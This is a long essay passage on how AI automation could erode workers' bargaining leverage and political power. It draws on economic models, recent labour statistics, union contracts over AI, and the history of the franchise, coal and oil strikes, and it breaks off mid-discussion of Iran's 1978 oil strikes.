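In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall set out the conditions under which a small group of workers can raise its pay. In his example, plasterers on a building site can push up their pay a long way if builders have no good substitute for them and buyers still want houses at a higher price. It helps if plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, and if the other trades and suppliers will accept less money rather than lose the work. Economists now use these conditions, known as Marshall's rules, to judge when an employer's demand for labour is insensitive to pay.

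Partial automation makes it easier for the remaining workers to win raises, because raising five salaries costs a company less than raising a hundred. Competition between companies weakens the workers' position. A company with thin profits has little to concede, and its customers may go to a rival during a strike, so $7 million is close to the largest loss the five workers could threaten. Even that threat works only if the five stay united and outsiders can't learn their job quickly.

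Some of today's bottleneck workers are probably managers. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models companies whose staff differ in their skills and in how well they help others work together. In its worked example, two coordinators are the worst in the economy at both coding and writing, yet each earns 2.41 units, nearly ten times their fallback, because they let everyone else work in larger teams. The researchers think current AI is still fairly poor at coordination, and they see steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work.

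Managers may not speak up for everybody else, because their interests are usually close to the owners'. Even if the last five employees were engineers with strong views about face recognition, the company could afford to make them rich, which it could not have done for a hundred.

### Why bottlenecks close

Each of the five engineers earns $1.46 million a year, which also makes them an obvious target for the next round of automation. Suppose someone offers AI that can do one engineer's job for $1 million a year. With that fallback, the company can bargain each engineer down to $530,000, so it keeps the engineers and doesn't buy the AI. A walkout by all five would cost it $2.35 million instead of $7 million. By the time the AI costs $100,000 a year, the five are back at $80,000 each, and the other 95 engineers are gone.

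*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that companies will automate tasks completely. Improving AI's accuracy becomes disproportionately expensive as it nears perfection, so it is often cheapest to have AI do most of a task and people do the rest. On this view, partial automation can last indefinitely. That would preserve jobs, but it would preserve workers' leverage only if the remaining work was hard to hand to someone else. The $1 million system also suggests that the option of full automation can hold down pay even if no company ever uses it. Full automation also becomes more worthwhile as the remaining workers demand more.

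In *We Won’t be Missed*, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can eventually do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand or become enormously expensive as the economy grows, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy might be bottleneck work, and live performance might be supplementary.

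In his proof, a bottleneck task that only people could do would stay fixed in supply while everything else grew. Its price would rise until the task was worth using computing power for, and then AI would take it over. People may keep some supplementary work for good, but their pay for it can never exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them.

Until then, people whose work AI cannot yet do may earn large wage premiums. How those premiums end depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can remove the premium suddenly. The rapid progress of AI in 2026 makes a sudden loss easier to imagine, at least for work done at a computer.

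Restrepo's result also implies that a general strike would have less effect. If everyone stopped working today, nearly all production would stop, because machines and people depend on each other. Once AI can do all bottleneck work, human work only adds to what the machines produce. A general strike would then reduce output only by the amount of the strikers' wages, which in his model shrink towards zero as a share of output.

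That world may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers combined and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers. The gap would be much smaller if AI could do the same work with far less computation than a brain uses, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

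Comparative advantage could keep people employed without preserving their leverage, which depends on having a task that machines cannot also do. Many economists expect it to protect people because of an argument David Ricardo made in the early nineteenth century. He showed that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything, because the partner does best to concentrate on what it makes relatively well. By the same reasoning, AI that is better than people at every task should leave some tasks to them, since computing power spent on one job is unavailable for another. Restrepo accepts that people would keep earning a wage for this reason, and in his model total wages end up at least as high as before AI. But when one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their prices. In the same way, machines could also do the tasks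 left to people.

Workers who control a bottleneck can also lose their leverage if their employer goes out of business. In Imas and colleagues' model, human teams can at first beat an AI that is more capable than the average person, because specialists make up for each other's weaknesses. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a combined competence of only 1.8 when working alone, as does a writer with the opposite scores, but a team with equal numbers of each reaches 5. If AI systems learn to coordinate so well that larger groups always produce more per member, companies staffed by AI can suddenly take over a market, and human pay can fall to the value of workers' fallback option. The model produces scenarios, not forecasts, but it suggests that workers with strong leverage over their own employer may be unable to use it, because a strike would send customers to a competitor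 staffed by AI.

### Good pay without leverage

Automation need not make workers poorer, even if it lowers the labour share. Hourly pay equals the value of an hour's output multiplied by the labour share, so if output per hour doubles while the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, pay rises by half. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI, provided that AI is not too close a substitute for labour.

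Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, in which nobody bargains and workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output. So their result cannot show whether workers kept any leverage. They also say that if the labour share fell because companies had gained market power, they would expect wages to fall too.

In the bargaining model too, workers can lose leverage without losing much pay. Suppose a richer economy raises the engineer's fallback to $120,000, and the AI also costs $120,000. The engineer then earns $120,000, nearly as much as at the start, but the company would lose no money if the engineer left.

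This is a problem for attempts to measure power by income. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as the human share of all labour income, counting what AI labour earns as a wage:

*human power = human wages ÷ (human wages + AI wages)*

The measure would be 100 percent for the engineer paid $120,000, because the company has not bought any AI, even though that engineer has no leverage. It would be about 56 percent for the company with five indispensable engineers, although those five can do as much damage as the original hundred.

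The formula also has internal problems. Stiefenhofer expects AI's wage to approach zero, but that would push the human share towards 100 percent for as long as anyone still has a paid job. His conclusion that human power collapses depends on his assumption that human wages fall exponentially. Under his production function, humans and AI would each receive a fixed share of income however much AI there was, so his measure would not change. When AI does all the work, his general formula gives a human share of zero, but the expression he prints for that case gives a positive number. His worry may be sound, but the formula doesn't support it. A better measure of leverage is how much the other side would lose if people stopped working.

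By that standard, jobs that last because customers want a human may offer little protection. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects employment to move towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes care, teaching, hospitality and the arts. Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people valued a human-made art print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, compared with 21 percent more for an AI-generated print. Imas also cites research that attributes over three quarters of past shifts between sectors to changes in what people wanted as they grew richer. By his count, relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

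Imas concedes that labour's share of income may still fall. The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on the essay, doubts that human services will keep their share of spending in the long run. He points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep giving them new things to buy.

Even if Imas is right about the jobs, the people in them might have no leverage over the companies that run the rest of the economy. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike, and he says the same of personal chefs and craft brewers. Truck drivers, by contrast, can bring a country to a halt because everyone else depends on what they carry.

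Borretti's examples are a little selective. Imas's list also includes nurses, whose strikes are serious. Baristas could also hurt Starbucks if customers come for the baristas, but that wouldn't give them leverage over a company that makes chips or runs data centres. When teachers and childcare workers strike today, they affect other employers partly because parents have to stay at home, leaving those employers short of staff. This would hardly affect an automated corporation.

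Rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming dictatorships, which seems to count against Borretti's argument. He answers that the material part of the economy remains just as vital when few people work in it. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, but strikers in other sectors can still paralyse the country, and he thinks office workers benefit from that power without having to use it. He dislikes this answer because it is hard to disprove, since democracy could look healthy until machines replaced the last dockers and truck drivers. The bargaining model is easier to test because it implies that pay and strike results should worsen in jobs exposed to automation as soon as employers have a believable substitute for workers.

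## Are workers already losing leverage to AI?

Official figures for 2025 and 2026 do not show a sudden loss of leverage across the workforce. More Americans quit their jobs in October 2026 than a year earlier, and employers laid off fewer. The clearest signs of a loss are among people in their early twenties looking for a first office job. They are also the hardest to organise, because many have no employer to bargain with.

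### Unions and strikes

In 2025, 10.0 percent of American employees belonged to a union, about half the 1983 rate of 20.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The rate had hardly changed since 2024. In the private sector it was 5.9 percent, and in some industries where people mostly work at a computer it was lower still, at 1.3 percent in professional and technical services and 0.8 percent in finance. Nearly all of the decline happened before AI could do office work, so AI cannot have caused it. But few of the workers most exposed to AI have a union to bargain for them.

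British unions are stronger. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) puts membership at 22.4 percent of employees in 2025, up from 22.0 percent. It warns that the survey behind these figures has become more volatile, so such a small rise may not be real. The longer trend is much clearer. According to the TUC, the federation of British unions, private-sector membership fell from 21.4 percent in 1995 to 12.1 percent in 2025.

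Major strikes in the United States involved more workers in 2025 than in 2024 but were much shorter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts strikes and the rare lockouts that involve at least 1,000 workers. About 306,800 people took part in stoppages that began in 2025, and they lost 1.5 million working days. In 2024, 271,500 people took part and lost 3.4 million days, according to the bureau's *271,500 workers idled during major work stoppages in 2024* (2025). In Canada, the days lost rose from 2.4 million to 4.3 million, the most since 1990, although The Maple (2026) reports that fewer workers took part.

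Three quarters of the Americans in these stoppages worked for state or local governments. Only 74,000 worked for private employers, or about one private-sector employee in 1,700. Strikes by teachers and city clerks can be effective, but they pressure governments and do little to restrain company owners. Healthcare is the main exception, since much of it is private. *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that healthcare and social assistance accounted for 40.3 percent of all strikers in a broader count that includes smaller disputes.

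The number of days lost to strikes is a poor measure of leverage. Workers with little leverage avoid strikes because they expect to lose, while those with more may get what they want just by setting a strike date. The bureau does not record what strikers won, so its figures cannot show whether strikes have become less effective in jobs that AI can do.

### Quitting and getting hired

Quits are a better measure of individual leverage, because people are more likely to leave when they expect to find another job. Americans quit 3.3 million jobs in October 2026, 320,000 more than a year earlier, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). That was 2.1 percent of all jobs, the second-highest monthly rate of 2026, as NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026) reports. Workers were in a much better position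 in 2022, when there were two vacancies for every unemployed person, compared with 1.1 in October 2026.

Employers advertised more positions in October than in September but hired slightly fewer people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). Economists call this a "low-fire, low-hire" market, in which people with jobs are fairly secure and people without a job struggle to find one. Job growth had still improved, from an average of 9,700 jobs a month in 2025 to 86,000 a month in 2026.

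Evidence from the industries most exposed to AI is mixed. In the information sector, which includes software, publishing and film, the layoff rate rose to 2.7 percent in October, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic. But *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) found that finance and professional services, which are also vulnerable to AI, led the rise in vacancies. The official survey does not record how much experience a vacancy requires, so it could miss a shift from hiring beginners to hiring experienced workers.

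Vacancies in the United Kingdom fell to 690,000 in August to October 2026, the lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026). Automation does not seem to be the main cause. Vacancies at businesses with fewer than ten employees fell by 22,000 over the quarter, as much as the national total. Small firms told the statistics office that labour costs and economic conditions were holding them back, and construction was among the industries with the largest falls.

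The labour share looks worse for workers. In the US business sector outside farming, it fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The decline would fit with automation weakening workers, but the share has been falling since about 2000, and it also falls when profits rise for reasons unrelated to automation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

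National totals can hide a loss that falls on one small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, with little sign of them where people used it for assistance.

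Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same company at the same time. This removes the effect of high interest rates if they made a company cut back on everyone equally, but not the effect of a shock that hit young programmers in particular, such as a company's decision to stop training beginners because money was tight.

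Pay hardly changed. This fits poorly with the bargaining model, in which a believable substitute lowers pay even if the employer never uses it. But employers dislike cutting current employees' pay, and many use fixed starting salaries, so they may find it easier to hire fewer beginners. If so, workers would lose leverage before their wages fell.

Other research supports the view that employers are cutting entry-level hiring. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI relative to those that did not, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than dismissals. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe, so the result is less conclusive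 than the sample size suggests.

Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reached the same conclusion more cautiously in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent, but this result was barely statistically significant. Because Anthropic sells AI, its economists may have a reason to play down the harm, though its chief executive has been among the most vocal in predicting it.

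Experienced workers may be gaining from the same change. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that wages in computer systems design, an industry highly exposed to AI, had risen by about 17 percent since late 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. He argues in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026) that AI can replace what beginners learn from textbooks but makes knowledge gained on the job more useful. Part of the increase could reflect a change in who is employed, since average pay rises when a company stops hiring its lowest-paid workers.

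The best evidence against any large effect comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official earnings records. It found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. The method is better at detecting lower pay among people who already have jobs than at counting people who were never hired.

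These studies cover weaker AI than employers can buy today. Most of their data end in 2025, before most of AI's gains on the Remote Labor Index. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence about early chatbots but only weak evidence about current models.

### What revenue per employee can show

Leading AI companies have high revenue per employee. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, took in $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025 with about 36,000 employees, or $3.6 million per employee. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and reportedly employed about 4,500 people early the next year, or roughly $2.9 million per employee. Walmart, with 2.1 million employees, takes in about $325,000 per employee.

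These figures mostly reflect high demand and outsourcing rather than automation. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and its more than 80,000 workers don't count as Nvidia employees. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies that have their own engineers and electricians. It was also reportedly planning to grow to about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which suggests that it still needs people.

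High revenue per employee can even mean that workers have more leverage. If 100 of Nvidia's best chip designers left, the company might lose far more than Walmart would if 100 cashiers did. High revenue per employee matters more because it means fewer people can object. At Walmart's revenue per employee, a company with OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue would need 40,000 employees. OpenAI has about a ninth as many people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

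### Is the law to blame, or technology?

EPI argues that the answer depends on how one thinks the labour market works. If employers compete hard for workers and nobody has much power over pay, then a large rise in inequality must come from changes in the supply of skills or the demand for them, and new technology is the obvious candidate. If employers have power over pay, then unions, minimum wages and unemployment matter a great deal, because they determine how much of that power employers can use.

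Its criticism of the research that blames technology is a good one. Economists cannot observe demand for graduates directly, so many have calculated it from how many workers have degrees and how much more they earn than others, assuming a competitive market. If the pay gap widens more than supply can explain, they attribute the difference to demand, and they have often credited computers. But the decline of unions could have widened the same gap.

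EPI also has a plausible account of why employers have so much power even in cities with many companies. Changing jobs takes time and money. An employee may have to find new childcare, switch health insurance and leave friends behind, so since long before AI, employers have been able to pay a little less than their rivals without losing everybody.

The evidence that automation has hurt some workers' wages has grown stronger since economists began measuring automation more directly. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to relative wage declines among groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. They found that falling union membership did not explain the pattern.

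That does not establish how much leverage workers lost to machines. Wage structure means the pay gaps between groups, such as graduates and people who left school at 16. A whole workforce can lose leverage over its employers without those gaps changing. The study also does not show what would have happened under different laws. If American unions had been as strong as Swedish ones, companies might have bought the same machines and shared more of the gains with workers.

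Rich countries have access to much the same technology, yet about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, compared with about two thirds of Danish employees, so technology alone cannot determine how organised workers are. But across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, union membership roughly halved between 1985 and the late 2010s, under governments of very different kinds. This suggests the decline had shared causes, which could include automation, trade and the move from factories to services.

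The two explanations also overlap. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that companies have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Workers have often won this extra pay through leverage, so stronger unions can make automation more attractive. How easily a company can then automate depends on the law, for instance on whether it may permanently replace strikers.

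EPI concludes that governments should strengthen workers' bargaining position rather than write rules for each new technology. That may be right even if automation causes most of the future damage, since organised workers can at least negotiate over it. EPI's optimism about AI is less convincing because it relies on the late 1990s, when there was plenty of work that the new technology could not do. EPI acknowledged that AI might be an exception, but saw no evidence of this at the time.

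### What unions have won

A few unions have already bargained over automation.

| Workers | Main demand | What they won | First contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024–25 | No automation, full or partial | No full automation, and a new job for each added semi-automated crane | 30 September 2030 |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limits on AI-written scripts | AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot make writers use it | 1 May 2026 |
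| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Control over digital copies of themselves | Consent and payment for the copies | 30 June 2026 |
| Oakland city workers, 2026 | No dismissal or discipline because of AI | Retraining or a transfer instead of dismissal | After three years |

The dockworkers had the strongest bargaining position. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas, which handle about half of the country's seaborne trade. Ships need a port to unload, and West Coast ports could have taken only part of the cargo. After three days the employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and the union suspended the strike to negotiate over automation. The two sides settled in January 2025, a week before the union could have struck again.

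Politics helped the dockworkers, as it had helped the strikers in Flint. With a presidential election five weeks away, President Biden refused to use his power to ask a court to suspend the strike for 80 days. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly took the union's side on automation. A government less worried about dockworkers' votes might have ended the strike in its first week.

Rotterdam has had an automated container terminal since 1993, so the technology in dispute was three decades old. American ports have less of it partly because of its cost, and because some automated terminals have been less productive than their owners hoped, but also because of the union's contracts. Workers who control a bottleneck can delay a technology for a long time if the employer cannot move the work elsewhere.

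Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors joined them for much of that time, in the first joint strike since 1960. Their threat was credible because the unions represented nearly everyone the studios wanted to hire and AI could not yet write a usable series. The studios could still show old films and foreign programmes while they waited, which helps explain why the strike lasted months when the dockworkers' lasted days.

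Both Hollywood contracts expired within three years, so the unions had to negotiate over AI again when it was far more capable. The writers reached a new four-year agreement in April 2026 without a strike. Short contracts let a union update its terms as the technology changes, but each renegotiation is also a chance for the employer to test whether it still needs the union.

The writers' protection has a larger gap, because studios promised not to replace writers with AI but never promised to make as many programmes. Television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, according to the Writers Guild of America West, as the strike stopped production and streaming services cut their spending. AI was not the main cause, but the fall shows that employers can hire fewer people without breaking a clause about AI. The contracts also bind only the studios that signed them, so a company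 that makes films mainly with AI could compete without signing.

Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, plans to use that company's humanoid robot, Atlas, in its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028. In January 2026, before any humanoid robots had arrived in Hyundai's plants, its South Korean union declared that none could enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. The declaration was a demand and did not bind the company.

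The threat by Hyundai's union is credible in South Korea because the union has tens of thousands of members, many of them at the Ulsan complex, and the law bars employers from bringing in outside replacements during a legal strike. Since March 2026, South Korean workers have also had a clearer right to strike over management decisions that affect their working conditions. But the robots are going first to Hyundai's plant in Georgia, which has no union. If they work well there, Hyundai could expand production in America and let its Korean factories shrink, even if the union could veto robots in Ulsan.

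Oakland's city workers won protection without striking. Newmoney.gr, a Greek business site, reports that IFPTE Local 21, which represents professional and technical staff, voted by 94.1 percent on 22 October 2026 to authorise a strike. Its members feared dismissal, surveillance and mistaken judgements of their work. They wanted notice before the city introduced new systems, information about how they worked, and a right to negotiate over their use.

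Local News Matters' *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5* (2026) gives the date of a threatened strike and the number of workers who could join it. The city's other large civilian union, SEIU Local 1021, was negotiating at the same time. Yassin's *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* (2026) reports that both unions reached tentative agreements within three days of a rally at which workers promised to strike. Pay would rise by 2.5 percent in each of the first two years and 4 percent in the third. Several sources told Yassin that the city had first offered no cost-of-living raise and demanded that staff pay more towards pensions and healthcare. Members still had to ratify the deal when he wrote.

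The AI clause was one item in a dispute mainly about money, so it is hard to tell how much the city gave up by granting it. The city may have given up little in the short run if it had no immediate plans to replace anyone. Oakland had also just offered its firefighters raises and agreed to a costly contract with its police, which made it harder to tell other workers that it was short of money.

Other unions have won similar clauses. In March 2026, eleven locals representing 12,000 employees of the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente agreed to contracts with new terms on AI that last until March 2030 (Random Lengths News, *UFCW Southern California Kaiser Permanente Workers Ratify New Contract*, 2026). San Francisco's teachers won protections after a strike in February, but their schools kept expanding their use of AI (Brown, *SF Educators Win Protections Against AI, but Tech Expansion Continues*,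 2026). The transport workers' union in Columbus, Ohio, has gone further, with a 2024 contract that gives it a veto over driverless vehicles in the regional bus service.

Most of these employers have to do their work in a particular place, while an automated corporation might not. Oakland cannot run its city services from Nevada, and a Los Angeles hospital has to treat patients in Los Angeles, but a software company could move its work to another office, a contractor or a data centre. Several of these employers are also governments, and strikes put pressure on them more through angry voters than through lost sales.

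### Jobs that nobody fills

Unions can defend employees, but AI's clearest effect so far is on people who do not yet have a job. Oakland's clause would help an employee whose work the city automates, but as reported, it does not require the city to replace that employee when they retire. Ten years of retirements could therefore leave a department with far fewer people, even if the clause fully protected every employee.

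In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers bring in machines in return for about $29 million to fund early retirement and guaranteed earnings for established members. As containers spread, the workforce shrank gradually, without mass layoffs. The union kept its power because the remaining dockworkers still controlled a bottleneck in shipping. A union without such a bottleneck may have little left to bargain with if it agrees to shrink. The East Coast rule of one new job per crane guards against this better because it protects positions as well as the people who hold them.

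Young office workers have neither kind of protection. Only 4.7 percent of American employees aged 16 to 24 belong to a union, the lowest rate of any age group. In the United Kingdom, the TUC reports that 37 percent of union members are now 50 or older, up from 22 percent in 1995. Because unions answer to their members, they will usually put those members' security ahead of jobs for non-members if they have to choose.

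Laws about layoffs may not protect these young people either. In February 2026 California's unions backed a bill that would make employers give 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* (2026). A company that stops replacing people who leave has laid nobody off, so it would not have to give notice, and most graduates would never learn that the job had existed.

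Slower hiring can also weaken the workers who remain. A bank that takes on 50 trainees a year instead of 200 will have fewer experienced analysts a decade later. If AI still cannot do an experienced analyst's work by then, those analysts will be scarce and may be able to demand a great deal. If AI can do the work, the bank will have removed most of its analysts without provoking a strike, because it never threatened enough of them at once.

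## Has political power followed the need for workers in the past?

If Amodei is right that democracy depends on the economy's need for people, ordinary people should have gained political power when the rich came to depend on their work, and they should have less power where the government can get its revenue from another source. The spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe is a test of the first prediction, and countries funded by oil are a test of the second. Both cases give the claim some support, but fear of revolt seems to have mattered at least as much as the need for labour.

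Being needed has not always been enough to give workers political power. Enslaved people in the American South had no political rights even though planters depended on them to grow cotton, because the planters could use violence to make them work.

### Why elites conceded the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, the rich men who controlled parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did this to avoid revolution. In their account, the elite could have promised money instead, but the poor would not have believed the promise, because the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the unrest passed. The vote was more believable because it let the poor set taxes themselves in later years, when they might no longer be able to threaten anyone.

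To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose four in five people are poor and earn $5,000 a year, while the rest earn $30,000. The highest workable tax rate is 40 percent, because above that the rich would move their wealth where the government couldn't tax it. The government divides the revenue equally among everyone. A revolution would destroy 48 percent of the economy, and the poor would divide what was left.

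| Situation | Average yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| The elite rules and pays nothing | $5,000 |
| The elite pays only during unrest, one year in ten | $5,200 |
| Revolution | $6,500 |
| The elite pays only during unrest, nine years in ten | $6,800 |
| The poor have the vote and set the tax | $7,000 |

Each member of the elite would lose everything in a revolution but would still have $22,000 a year in a democracy. If unrest is rare, occasional payments are worth less to the poor than a revolution, so the elite has to concede the vote. If unrest is almost constant, the poor can count on the payments, and the elite can stay in power by making them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to the paper, so its general logic is more reliable than the exact point at which the elite gives way.

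This means that well-organised workers may be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, became democratic later than Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker. Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state early but kept real power from the people. Men over 25 could vote in national elections, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers. If this explanation is right, workers can have enough leverage to win benefits without gaining political power.

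Labour hardly enters the model. The poor threaten to seize the elite's property, but the elite's income would stay the same if every poor person stopped working. The poor succeed because they might win a revolt and because they are a majority, which makes the vote valuable to them. In principle, an elite with a fully automated economy would have the same reason to concede as one with mills full of workers, as long as a revolt could still succeed.

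Work does matter indirectly. Factories and cities brought together people who could organise, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in a footnote that crowded cities may make revolt a more frequent threat. In a later book, quoted by the blog *Thought Provokers*, they list strikes, demonstrations and riots among the threats that force an elite to act.

### Riots, strikes and mutinies

Fear of unrest explains Britain's first large electoral reform better than the need for workers does. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it in 1831, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The unrest of the previous twenty years included the Luddite and Swing riots, in which textile workers and farm labourers smashed machines that threatened their jobs. The rioters were losing leverage as workers, but they could still frighten a government. They gained little, because the Reform Act of 1832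 mainly gave votes to middle-class men and left the electorate at 813,000 in a population of about 24 million. Working-class men became the majority of voters in the towns only after the act of 1867, which followed an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park.

Strikes played a more direct part in Sweden. Workers went on strike to demand the vote before the reform of 1909, and labour protests in November 1918 persuaded conservatives that a revolution was possible. In Germany, the old rulers also needed people, but as soldiers. Democracy came there in 1918 and 1919, after the army had collapsed and some of its units had revolted.

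Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations for the extension of the vote and find them weaker. New ideas about equality had spread widely by the early nineteenth century, so they can't easily explain why Sweden and Germany followed so long after Britain and France. The hope of winning grateful new voters doesn't easily explain Britain's 1867 act either, because the Conservatives who passed it added most of the votes in towns, where they were weak, and lost the next election.

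Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their theory does not explain why women got the vote. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never came close to starting a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson mostly credit changed attitudes, and add that votes for women were unlikely to move much money from rich to poor. Many people credit women's work during the First World War, which would link the vote to the need for workers. But French women also worked in munitions factories during that war, and they could not vote until 1945.

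British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later studied more countries and found that democracy does not reduce inequality everywhere, so the poor did not always gain as much from the vote as the model implies.

The model's most important assumption for anyone worried about automation is that an elite can never take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, drops this assumption and allows the elite to mount a coup. A coup is more tempting in a very unequal country because the rich have more to lose from democracy. Automation could plausibly increase inequality and make a popular revolt easier to suppress, and in this model both would be bad for democracy. But the paper draws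 partly on the experience of Latin America, and so far no country as rich as France or the United States is today has lost its democracy to a coup.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Labour matters far more in *Carbon democracy* (2009), by Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist at Columbia University. Mitchell starts with coal, which came from a few mining districts and reached factories and cities along a small number of railways and canals. Miners, railway workers and dockers could therefore cut off much of a country's energy by stopping work together. Nobody had that power when people burned wood from scattered forests. Miners also worked in pairs deep underground, where managers could not watch them, and they were ready to defend this independence.

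Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. In 1889, strikes in German mines shocked the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, into supporting labour reforms. Mitchell argues that decades of such threats helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and the welfare state.

The dates fit only part of this argument. Britain's voting reforms of 1832 and 1867 and France's first experiment with votes for all men in 1848 came before the great coal strikes. Coal better explains the labour laws and welfare programmes that began in the 1880s and 1890s, and perhaps the last extensions of the vote around 1918.

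Mitchell argues that oil weakened this kind of leverage because it needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, where managers can supervise the workers. Pumps and pipelines replace railway crews. Oil is also easy to ship across oceans. From the 1920s onwards, 60 to 80 percent of the world's oil was exported, compared with about 15 percent of its coal. If a strike stopped one oilfield, tankers could load somewhere else. After the Second World War, the United States used some of its Marshall Plan aid for rebuilding Europe to help move the continent from coal to Middle Eastern oil. Mitchell writes that officials justified this partly as a way to undermine the miners.

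A strike by British miners helped bring down a government in 1974. When they struck again in 1984, power stations had large stocks of coal and burned much more oil, and after a year the miners went back to work without an agreement. They had lost their leverage but could still vote. Western European countries had also greatly expanded their welfare states while switching from coal to oil. This does not fit well with a simple reading of Mitchell, although European industry still needed millions of other workers in those decades.

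### The Iranian oil strikes

Iran's oil workers used as much leverage as any miners ever had. The shah had survived months of mass demonstrations before the oil workers began to strike in September 1978, according to *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018). On 28 September, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still expected him to stay in power for another ten years, but he was gone less than four months later.

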